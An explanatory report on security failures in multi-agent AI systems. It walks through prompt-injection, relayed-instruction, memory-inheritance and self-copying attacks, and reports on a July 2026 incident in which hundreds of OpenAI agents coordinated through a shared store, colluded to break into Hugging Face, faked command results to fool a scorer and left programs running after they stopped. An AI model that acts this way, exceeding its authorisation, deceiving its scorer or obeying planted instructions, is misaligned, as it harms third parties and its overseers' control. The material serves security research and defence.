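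An agent can also gain trust when it is created. Many systems let an agent create subagents for parts of a task and give them some or all of its memory. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) identifies four weaknesses in how OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, manages this. Subagents could inherit their parent's memory without restriction, use tools their role didn't require, keep relying on memory after it went out of date, and shut down other subagents they had no authority over. Attacks on each of the four weaknesses succeeded, and they also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the framework is the cause.

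Inherited memory is a particularly good hiding place for a planted instruction. A message at least arrives from outside, so the receiving agent can be wary of it. An instruction in inherited memory is part of what the subagent starts out knowing. Cai and colleagues propose a formal rule for what a subagent $b$ may receive from its parent $a$. If $m(a)$ is the parent's memory and $\sigma(a,b)$ a part selected for the child, then

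$$m(b) \subseteq \begin{cases} m(a) & \text{full inheritance} \\ \sigma(a,b) & \text{partial inheritance} \\ \varnothing & \text{no inheritance} \end{cases}$$

The rule limits how much a parent agent can pass to its children, but it doesn't ensure that what passes is sound. With full inheritance, a parent whose memory contains a planted instruction can pass it to every child without breaking the rule. The researchers recommend passing on only what the child's role requires. This makes the instruction less likely to be passed on, but someone still has to make the selection correctly.

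### A leak that access controls don't stop

Companies usually control sensitive data by deciding which people may read it. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) showed how a confused deputy can get around this. In the paper's test system, a central agent called the orchestrator received the user's questions. It could ask one agent to query a staff database and another to send emails. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers, and the database agent could open the private table only for users allowed to see it.

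The attacker had no such right but could write text into the public table. The attack took effect when a privileged user asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers and told the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The orchestrator passed this instruction to the email agent, and no agent exceeded its permissions at any step.

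The researchers tried ten attacks, each with and without knowledge of the database's layout. Five questions, three database sizes and ten repetitions brought the total to 3,000 runs per model. The table gives the average number of questions per successful leak, as a range over the three database sizes.

| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
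| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, otherwise no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

Naik and colleagues warn that a leak rate of just one in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. If each person asks one question a day, the chance of at least one leak in that time is about 63%. This assumes every question retrieves the planted text, though in a large database few questions may do so. Still, the attacker needs only one success, and the planted text stays in place until someone removes it.

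Claude Sonnet 4's clean record depended on the other agents. When it was the orchestrator over agents running GPT-4.1 mini, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model's rewording of the planted instruction hid its purpose, so the orchestrator never saw the wording it would have rejected. When the roles were reversed and Claude Sonnet 4 read the database, the attack succeeded at most once in 84 questions, and never in most settings. The agent that first reads outside text therefore seems to matter more than the orchestrator, although these figures come from only one pair of models.

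Testing agents separately doesn't predict such results well. In a variant without the email agent, the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted this when working alone as the database agent. With another copy of itself as orchestrator, it leaked the data about once in 78 questions for the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 for the others. Adding an orchestrator also made GPT-4.1 mini more vulnerable, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less vulnerable.

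### Messages altered on the way

In relayed injection, an honest agent passes on malicious text. An attacker can also change the messages between agents without compromising the agents themselves. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an agent-in-the-middle attack. The attacker in the study controlled only the messages and had to keep to the format and role that the receiving agent expected. A language model wrote the altered messages, adapting them to the conversation and revising its approach as it went. The attack worked across several frameworks, communication structures and applications.

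An attacker in this position needs access to the channel, for instance through a compromised server that forwards messages. This access is harder to get than permission to edit a web page. A well-understood defence is for the sending agent to sign each message with a cryptographic key, so that the receiver can detect any later change. Signing doesn't prevent relayed injection, because the planning agent in the lunch example would have signed the order for lemon cakes itself. The two attacks can produce the same bad message, so an operator who finds one has to find out where the text changed before choosing a remedy.

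### Weaknesses in real protocols and products

A malicious agent can also attack the agent that asks it for help. In October 2025, before A2A had reached its first stable version, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A financial assistant used A2A to ask a malicious research assistant for market news. Before delivering the news, the research assistant exchanged other messages with the financial assistant.

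In one demonstration, a malicious agent asked a financial assistant a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the agent got the assistant to buy ten shares the user hadn't asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the finished news summary. Unlike a document with planted instructions, which allows only one attempt, a malicious agent can adjust its approach after each reply.

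Unit 42 says that the attack doesn't exploit a flaw in A2A and that it hasn't seen the attack used outside its own tests. Any protocol that lets agents converse would allow the same attack. The risk is greatest between organisations, where A2A's opacity keeps the customer from seeing what the other agent is or why it is asking.

In October 2026, reports described a related problem in systems that use MCP. The security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. He calls the technique protocol pivoting. One agent receives a malicious instruction and passes it to another as an ordinary task. The second agent carries it out because it trusts other agents in the same system. The first agent is often a minor one, such as a translation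 agent, with weak filters or none. According to the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, each protocol monitors what enters it, but nothing monitors what passes from one protocol to another.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that this is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He is right about the mechanism, which is the same as in the lunch example. A separate name could still be useful if it led companies to check messages inside their networks as well as those coming in. But suggesting that MCP was the cause would do harm, since replacing the protocol wouldn't make the receiving agent less likely to take a message as an order.

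The name also covers faults of different kinds and severity. The weakness at Rapid7 scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity, and the one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. Google's software could follow a redirect to an internal address without properly checking where it led. This is a classic confused deputy, because an outsider uses the server's position inside the network. It would be a fault even without a language model, and Google applied an ordinary fix, restricting which addresses the software may contact. Mohiuddin's attacks were proofs of concept, and neither report describes criminals using them.

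### Will agents always fall for prompt injection?

Google could fix its fault because a rule can specify which addresses are allowed. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no rule can specify what is allowed for every message an agent has to judge. The paper starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. The paper extends the theory from sharing information to taking actions, and its argument has four premises.

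1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation, for example whether a department head really approved a refund.
2. A useful agent sometimes has to act on messages that report such facts.
3. The agent can't verify all of these facts before it acts.
4. An attacker can write a false message that looks the same to the agent as a true one.

Suppose that an agent faces such a pair of messages and acts on what it sees with probability $p$. It can't tell the two situations apart, so $p$ is the same in both. The probability of acting on the false message and the probability of ignoring the true one then satisfy

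$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

Better reasoning doesn't help an agent that has no information to distinguish true messages from false ones. It can err by acting on a false message or by ignoring a true one, and at least one of these errors has a probability of 50% or more. For example, an agent that acts 30% of the time falls for 30% of the false messages and ignores 70% of the true ones.

The mathematics is simple and sound, so any dispute has to be about the premises. The third premise is the easiest to attack. An agent can ask the user, look up the approval in the company's records or require a signed message, and any of these may show which message is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and say that their theorem doesn't prove that such a pair exists in every deployment. But they reply that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing others. Asking the user often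 also makes an agent less useful.

The fourth premise doesn't hold for many current attacks. The prompts in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests demanded that the agent run a suspicious command immediately. A careful reader could have distinguished them from genuine work, so a model that obeys them is making an avoidable mistake. The impossibility argument is about the attacks that would still succeed after models stopped making such mistakes.

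The theorem also doesn't account for how much harm the remaining errors do. Suppose that one claim in 1,000 is false, and that acting on it does 500 times as much harm as acting on a true one does good. Over 1,000 claims, an agent that always acts does 999 units of good and 500 of harm, so acting is still worthwhile. If the harm is 2,000 times as great, the agent should refuse or ask. Offices already use spending limits and second signatures for large sums to reduce losses from human fraud. An agent that can't make large payments alone may still fall for a false message, but it can't lose much as a result. Such limits also block some legitimate actions, so they don't refute the theorem, but they let the developer choose which error to accept.

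The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. An agent that acts on claims it can't check will make some mistakes, however good the model is. How frequent or serious those mistakes are depends on what the agent can check and what it is allowed to do.

Experiments in the same paper suggest they can be frequent. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for summaries. The attacker had three attempts and could revise each email up to 15 times per attempt. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user giving permission. The conditions favoured the attacker, which could read the assistant's instructions. Those instructions also removed the simplest check by telling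 the assistant to act without asking the user for confirmation.

In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection did worse than the ordinary version. When the user had authorised only reading, the ordinary model replied to 54.0% of emails that falsely claimed permission, while the trained model replied to 88.2%. The trained model also replied more often to emails that made no such claim, so the training seems to have weakened its attention to what the user had allowed. The test covered only one model trained this way, and other training methods may do better.

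### Do newer models resist peer requests better?

Newer models do better in some related tests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants an email thread in which a colleague made two requests, one that the user had authorised and one that would send information outside the company without approval. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, the newer GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside communication needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never carried out the unauthorised request, but GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of cases. Emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on GPT-5.2 89.3% of the time and on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time.

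Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 6% for an accidental mix-up and 96.7% for a determined attacker, so a low rate in the first kind of test is poor evidence about the second. Older models' results also vary with the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4 installed malicious software for a peer in Lupinacci and colleagues' study but leaked nothing in the main version of OMNI-LEAK.

Models also complied with fewer unauthorized requests when they had prior experience with the sender. In some scenarios, the user allowed a colleague to make certain requests, and the colleague then asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases when this was the colleague's first request, and in 7.0% after a series of legitimate ones. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. A subagent created for a single task normally starts without such a history. Giving it the parent agent's memory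 would supply that history, but would also pass on anything an attacker had planted in the memory.

None of these newer tests compared how older and newer models respond to the same request from a peer agent, so they can't show whether models have become less obedient to peers. Such a comparison would also need to vary the sender while keeping the wording and the receiving agent's job the same. That would settle the question that Lupinacci and colleagues' peer test left open.

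## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

A self-copying instruction is injected text that combines an effect the attacker wants with a request that the receiving agent pass the text on. The caterer's line in the lunch example had no such request, so the damage ended after one office bought ten lemon cakes. If the line had also asked assistants to repeat it whenever they discussed caterers with other assistants, each agent that complied would have become a new source, and the line could have reached offices whose agents never opened the caterer's page.

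Relayed injection can also carry text through several agents, but only because they report what they read during one job. Text that includes an instruction to copy it can keep spreading after that job ends. Even if the text has no harmful effect, or no effect besides copying itself, it still takes up agents' time and memory.

Some computer worms, programs that spread copies of themselves between computers, now use language models too. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one from the University of Toronto. Its language model examines each computer it reaches, devises an attack for that computer and revises the attack if it fails. The researchers tested the worm only in a contained virtual network. Mogensen (2026) reports in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that they think it could help the world prepare for such malware. In an Anthropic experiment,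 small models copied themselves between devices such as Android TV boxes. In Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones*, a security expert notes that the models were slow and the test conditions simplified.

These worms copy software and need a weakness that lets them into the next computer, while a self-copying instruction needs only an agent that reads text and can write it somewhere else. Repairing faulty software doesn't stop the instruction, because the agent copies it using permissions the agent already has.

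### When the spread grows and when it dies out

Call an agent infected if it has taken up the text and will try to pass it on. If an infected agent reaches $k$ others, and each takes up the text with probability $p$, the average number of new infections it causes is

$$R = kp$$

Those agents cause $R^2$ further infections on average, the next ones $R^3$, and so on. These numbers shrink if $R$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent condition, that the text tends to spread if agents meet more than $1/p$ others.

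One value of $p$ from their experiments is 0.55. If each agent meets one other, $R$ is 0.55, and a single infected agent leads to about 1.2 further infections on average before the spread ends. If each meets two, $R$ is 1.1 and the spread can grow, but slowly, with an average of 2.6 infected agents in the tenth generation.

Growth on average doesn't mean growth every time, because the first few agents may all happen to ignore the text. The probability $q$ that the spread from one agent dies out is the smallest solution of

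$$q = (1-p+pq)^k$$

With $p = 0.55$, the chance that a spread from a single start dies out is 67% with two contacts per agent and 15% with three. An attacker can make survival more likely by starting in many places. With two contacts per agent and ten independent starts, the chance that at least one spread survives is about 98%.

The model leaves out several things that matter for agents, including persistence. An agent that meets one other agent a day and keeps the text for a week has seven contacts, so its $R$ is 3.85 rather than 0.55. Persistence also makes the text harder to remove, because an agent that has lost it can pick it up again from a neighbour that still has it.

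Agents also differ in how susceptible they are. If one in ten can't be infected, the $R$ of 1.1 falls to 0.99. But if the susceptible agents mostly talk to each other, infections can still grow within their group while the average $R$ for the whole network is below 1. The model also assumes that $p$ stays the same, but agents often reword what they pass on, which can make the text more or less infectious. Growth eventually stops because infected agents mostly meet agents that already have the text.

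### Morris II and Prompt Infection

The best-known early example is Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented in 2024 and named after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. Lee and Tiwari (2024) write in *Prompt Infection* that the attack compromised one user's AI assistant and spread to others, for example by email. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the software does much of the copying in this kind of attack. It stores incoming messages word for word and later retrieves them for the model, so the attacker doesn't have to get an agent to keep the text.

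Lee and Tiwari applied the idea to agents that work together. In their experiments, the first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the attacker's text, and other agents summarised, edited and rewrote its output. Lee and Tiwari compared a self-copying version of the text with one that only got the first agent to relay an instruction to the second.

When every agent could see the whole message history, instructions that copied themselves raised the success rate for scams and similar attacks by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, instructions that didn't copy themselves seldom got past the second agent. This is to be expected, since they reach every agent only if the history is shared. However, in data theft with a shared history and more than three agents, the version without copying did about 8% better, probably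 because each agent had one fewer task to get wrong.

These attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5. A model that follows instructions precisely also copies them precisely. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the text, while GPT-3.5 more often tried to comply but made errors.

They also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The text reached all ten agents of the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 of the largest by about turn 11. Lee and Tiwari conclude that the spread is more efficient in larger populations, but any number that multiplies at each step shows the same pattern. A number that doubles every turn takes 3.3 turns to grow from 1 to 10 and only 5.6 to grow from 1 to 50.

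Whether the text spread or died out depended on the agents' memory. Each agent could recall three memories at a time, which the software chose by relevance, age and an importance score from the model. The text spread through the town when it included wording that led the model to score it as important. Without that wording, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

### Files that agents load by themselves

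Newer agents keep much more than three memories. Many frameworks automatically load an agent's memory files and similar notes at the start of each session or at regular intervals, so an attacker who gets text into one of these files doesn't need to send it again.

In May 2026, Zha and Wang tested this in three open-source frameworks (*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*), which they don't name because the maintainers were still working on fixes. Their software searched the frameworks' source code for files that an agent can write to and whose contents later reach the model, and found 31. The most useful to an attacker were task files that the framework reads on a schedule to check whether the agent has work to do.

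The cycle began with one message in a shared channel. An agent read it and saved its content in a task file. At the next scheduled check, the framework loaded the file, and the agent posted the text where other agents would read it. Nobody had to click or approve anything. The text infected a chain of three agents in each framework, and another chain that crossed from one framework to another. Zha and Wang had optimised the text to keep its meaning when agents summarised or paraphrased it.

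The experiment shows that the cycle can work in realistic software, but gives little evidence of how often it does. The paper reports a 100% success rate for both models tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without giving the number of attempts. Neither model is recent, and the chains were short.

Removing permission to send messages stopped agents from spreading the text, and removing permission to write files stopped them from keeping it. Only removing both permissions stopped both behaviors, and few agents would be useful with neither permission.

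Zha and Wang therefore propose that the framework mark a file as tainted once it contains text from an untrusted source, and refuse to load it for an agent that can still take risky actions. An agent that has just read an outside message can't take those actions until something other than the model has checked the content. They prove that the cycle can't be completed if the framework enforces this without gaps, and in one of the three frameworks it blocked every attack they had shown. The rule may hinder agents' work more than that test suggests, because it treats sending a message to another agent as a risky action, so the reading agent in the lunch example would need approval before it could report the price of a sandwich.

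Other stored material can also hold and spread these instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of such attacks, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that stored its instructions in code repositories and spread through them among coding assistants.

### The "mind virus" experiments

Papadopoulos and colleagues, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, studied text that spreads by persuasion. They call an idea or goal a mind virus if it gets the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To find effective texts, they had a language model write candidates, measured how well each spread, and had the model revise the best ones over several generations.

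In the first setting, six agents shared a programming project. One was infected from the start and could only send messages. At the end, another model read each agent's memory file and judged whether the agent advocated the idea. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread in nearly all the models tested. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 agents but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. When the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which would have to convince the rest, the spread usually stopped there.

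The second setting was a chain of brief meetings. At every meeting, two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then the software erased their context windows, leaving only their files. One of these files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's identity and goals, and the software adds it to the system prompt. The idea for this file comes from OpenClaw, whose inherited memory was discussed in the previous section. The four texts in this test asked for actions: writing an advertisement for a digital coin, secretly marking files in a code project, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source.

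The table shows what happened when agents that were infected in one meeting went on to the next.

| Where the agent kept the text | Share of cases | Next agent infected | Agent didn't pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The choice of file mattered mainly because it affected how often the sender tried to pass the text on. Agents with the text in their identity file tried in 77% of cases, while the others did so in about 32%. An agent that had to open a file to find the text often overlooked or dismissed it.

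Zha and Wang compared two kinds of file that the framework loads automatically, and found that text in the system prompt is less effective than text that arrives like a user's message. The table compares one such file with files the agent must choose to read, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Both suggest that automatic loading is the main danger.

The table also shows how much the branching model depends on its averages. Across both rows, $p$ is about 0.50, so with two contacts per agent, $R$ is about 1.01 instead of 1.1, which means almost no growth.

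### Twenty steps and what changed on the way

All four texts were still spreading after 20 meetings in a row, but the researchers ran 20 attempts at every step and continued from whichever succeeded. With $p = 0.55$, the chance that all 20 attempts at a step fail is about one in nine million. In a single line of agents that each meet only one other, the chance of getting through 20 steps would be about six in a million. The runs therefore show that the texts stayed infectious, but not that they would reach a growing number of agents in a real network.

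The instructions stayed infectious partly because they included a request to copy them word for word. Ideas that agents put in their own words tended to change. One text about American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on a particular processor and operating system. The altered versions spread as well as the originals, so an attacker may start a message that spreads but loses its intended meaning.

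Some changes made the text look more trustworthy, as when agents softened its commands or added the names of agents that had passed it on. The researchers tested the surviving versions again, with 50 attempts each, and some versions of the advertisement and the installation script did better than the originals. But the sampling error is about seven points for each version, and picking the best of several exaggerates the gain. The 20-step runs were also artificial, since the researchers erased every file except the identity file between meetings.

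Most of the evolved texts had an odd style, with references to resonance, consciousness and protocols. A filter might look for such words, but it would be easy to evade, because much of the style came from how the model that generated the texts usually writes, and some versions without it spread well.

### Which agents resisted, and why a warning worked

More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain, and even the agent that started with the text in its identity file removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, but less so when its identity file was blank. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the programming project, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Rejecting one harmful idea is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse to copy other things.

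Agents with a blank identity file picked up the text more easily than agents with work to do. Work limited the spread mainly because infected agents were distracted by their tasks and didn't pass the text on. Agents that believed they were meeting strangers on a social network were more suspicious and picked up the text less often.

The most effective protection was one paragraph in the identity file warning that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was the sign of such an idea. The warning stopped all four action texts from spreading. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to clean its own file.

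Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve texts that would get past the warning. Over 15 generations, they produced more than 150 candidates. None spread beyond one step, and the best spread that far about 5% of the time. They tested only Claude Haiku 4.5 and didn't start from known jailbreaks, which they think might do better.

The warning has an advantage over most defences against prompt injection because its target is easier to describe. A self-copying instruction has to include a request to copy it, usually an explicit one, or agents stop passing it on. Ordinary injections can contain any request, so no short description covers them all. But legitimate messages can also include requests to pass them on. If a manager's agent announces a new delivery address and asks its colleagues to tell their subagents, a literal reading of the warning would require them to refuse. An operator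 would need to test for such refusals before using the warning everywhere.

### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

The published reports contain no confirmed case of a self-copying instruction spreading between agents in ordinary use. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had produced self-copying prompt injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied them into their own emails and files, but only in simulations. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) also names code comments as a carrier. OpenAI plans to train future models against such copying.

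Several real incidents come close to instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma. Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 software packages. The malware used configuration files for AI coding assistants, but it spread as software through the systems developers use to share code.

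In another case, the security company Symantec set up a fake AI service as a trap and caught a malicious agent that was looking for exposed AI systems to take over. The agent sent the trap its complete instructions, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. This comes close to passing on a self-copying instruction, but Symantec didn't say how many systems the agent had taken over, and nothing shows that any of them recruited others. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a third case, in which an AGENTS.md file planted on a customer's computer contained instructions for agents to install malware, but the instructions didn't copy themselves.

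Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for agents. They found several attempts to make text spread from agent to agent, but no good evidence that any had worked. In their own imitation of the site, no text that relied on agents alone spread beyond the agents that read the original post. Some posts infected an agent that read them, but that agent diluted the text too much in its own posts to infect another.

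Attackers may also have had little reason to use self-copying instructions. In many current systems, controlling one agent already gives access to the computer that all of them share, and on a social network it is easier to post the same message a thousand times than to make it copy itself. Self-copying becomes worthwhile when the agent an attacker wants to reach, perhaps one that can make payments, gets messages only from other agents inside the company. Such instructions could also spread unnoticed for some time, because a scanner that looks for malicious programs would not flag a few sentences in a memory file. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be for an ordinary worm.

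## Agents that coordinate through channels nobody planned

Agents can influence one another without an attacker planting a message. Agents that can leave text in a shared place may use it to communicate, even when their operator wants them to work alone. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents communicated this way during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository.

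### Cooperation, coordination and collusion

Planned cooperation is joint work that an operator has arranged, as when a planning agent gives a job to a booking agent. In unplanned coordination, agents adapt their actions to one another without anyone arranging it. Collusion is joint action against the interests of those the agents work for. Agents could collude in messages that their operator expects them to send. Coordination through an unplanned channel may be harmless to the operator, as when agents swap useful tips.

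Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove that agents are coordinating or colluding, because copies of one model tend to react alike. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut on 90% of impossible tasks and 10% of possible ones, and half the tasks are impossible. Two copies given the same task will make the same choice 82% of the time without communicating, compared with 50% if their choices were unrelated.

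To show coordination, an investigator needs evidence that one agent's action depended on another's. Logs can provide this if they show an agent using information it could only have got from another agent, or dropping its plan just after reading a message. A better test would be to run the same agents with the channel blocked and see which behaviour disappears. To show collusion, the investigator also has to show that the joint action went against the operator's interests. The case is stronger if the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised this. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to ask after an incident whether instances of a model colluded.

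### How the message board began

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Most of these agents were supposed to work alone, but many could fetch software from the same internal store. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the store asking others to upload it, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Other agents began finding such notes the next day and left their own. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the habit grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, but it doesn't present this as a tested result.

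An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff following up an alert found that agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI then rebuilt the store after an outage in early July, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders responsible for the response hadn't grasped the board's importance when security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day.

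### What the messages contributed

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research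 model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags at once. The days of work that followed did not raise their scores.

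Much of that work depended on messages. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

The board also let agents run some experiments that a lone agent couldn't have. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scoring. Some agents therefore left programs running that would report to the board after the agents had stopped. One such report revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

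The attack grew out of discoveries the agents shared. On 10 July, an agent posted Hugging Face credentials it had found on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. These agents had different tasks and had started at different times, so the similarity of their models alone is unlikely to explain why they all turned to Hugging Face within hours.

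Other shared habits may have arisen independently. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used the mailbox. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a mailbox and wrote that it would follow the new convention.

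The coordination didn't always work well. Agents developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing plans, and one dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another objected that this would be social engineering. But a different agent went ahead with a risky proposal after allowing only about 40 seconds for objections. Agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

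### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
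| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass their test, and most of these agents had both reasons. When the classifier had to pick a main reason, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and getting solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues found the two reasons hard to separate and had no time to check the classifications carefully.

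Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. The agents that recruited them often looked for ones that had little budget left or expected the scorer to reject them anyway, so the volunteers may not have been acting out of loyalty to the group. One volunteer still had a very large budget, but before agreeing, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

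This was collusion by the definition above, because the agents acted together and against OpenAI's interests. Many recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent refused to take part because the activity looked malicious. In all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

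There is much less evidence that the agents shared a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked the results of their own commands, but these were small tests, and the agents reasoned about such tampering as a way to fool the automated scorer. The agents may also have treated messages on the board as legitimate orders, because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. OpenAI describes a case in which one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The trust between agents that makes relayed injection possible can evidently cause problems without an outside attacker.

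### What remains unknown about the incident

Nobody has shown what the same agents would have done without the board. In May, an agent looking for a missing file used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials, and OpenAI's technical report describes no help from other agents. So agents didn't need a group to use a stranger's account, though the scale of the July attack probably did depend on one. Running the same tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, with and without a board, would test the board's effect.

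Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, or whether the agents would have found a way to make their cheating look legitimate. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

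The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Investigators could at least read the messages on the board. They would have much less to examine if agents hid their messages in ordinary-looking text.

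### Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them, have an open channel but no common task. It opened on 28 January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic-based communities. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, put its size at about 2.6 million registered agents. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2.6 million posts over 78 days, but they came from only 175,886 agents. About 64% of the posts matched patterns for cryptocurrency topics, and 14% repeated a title that the same agent had already used.

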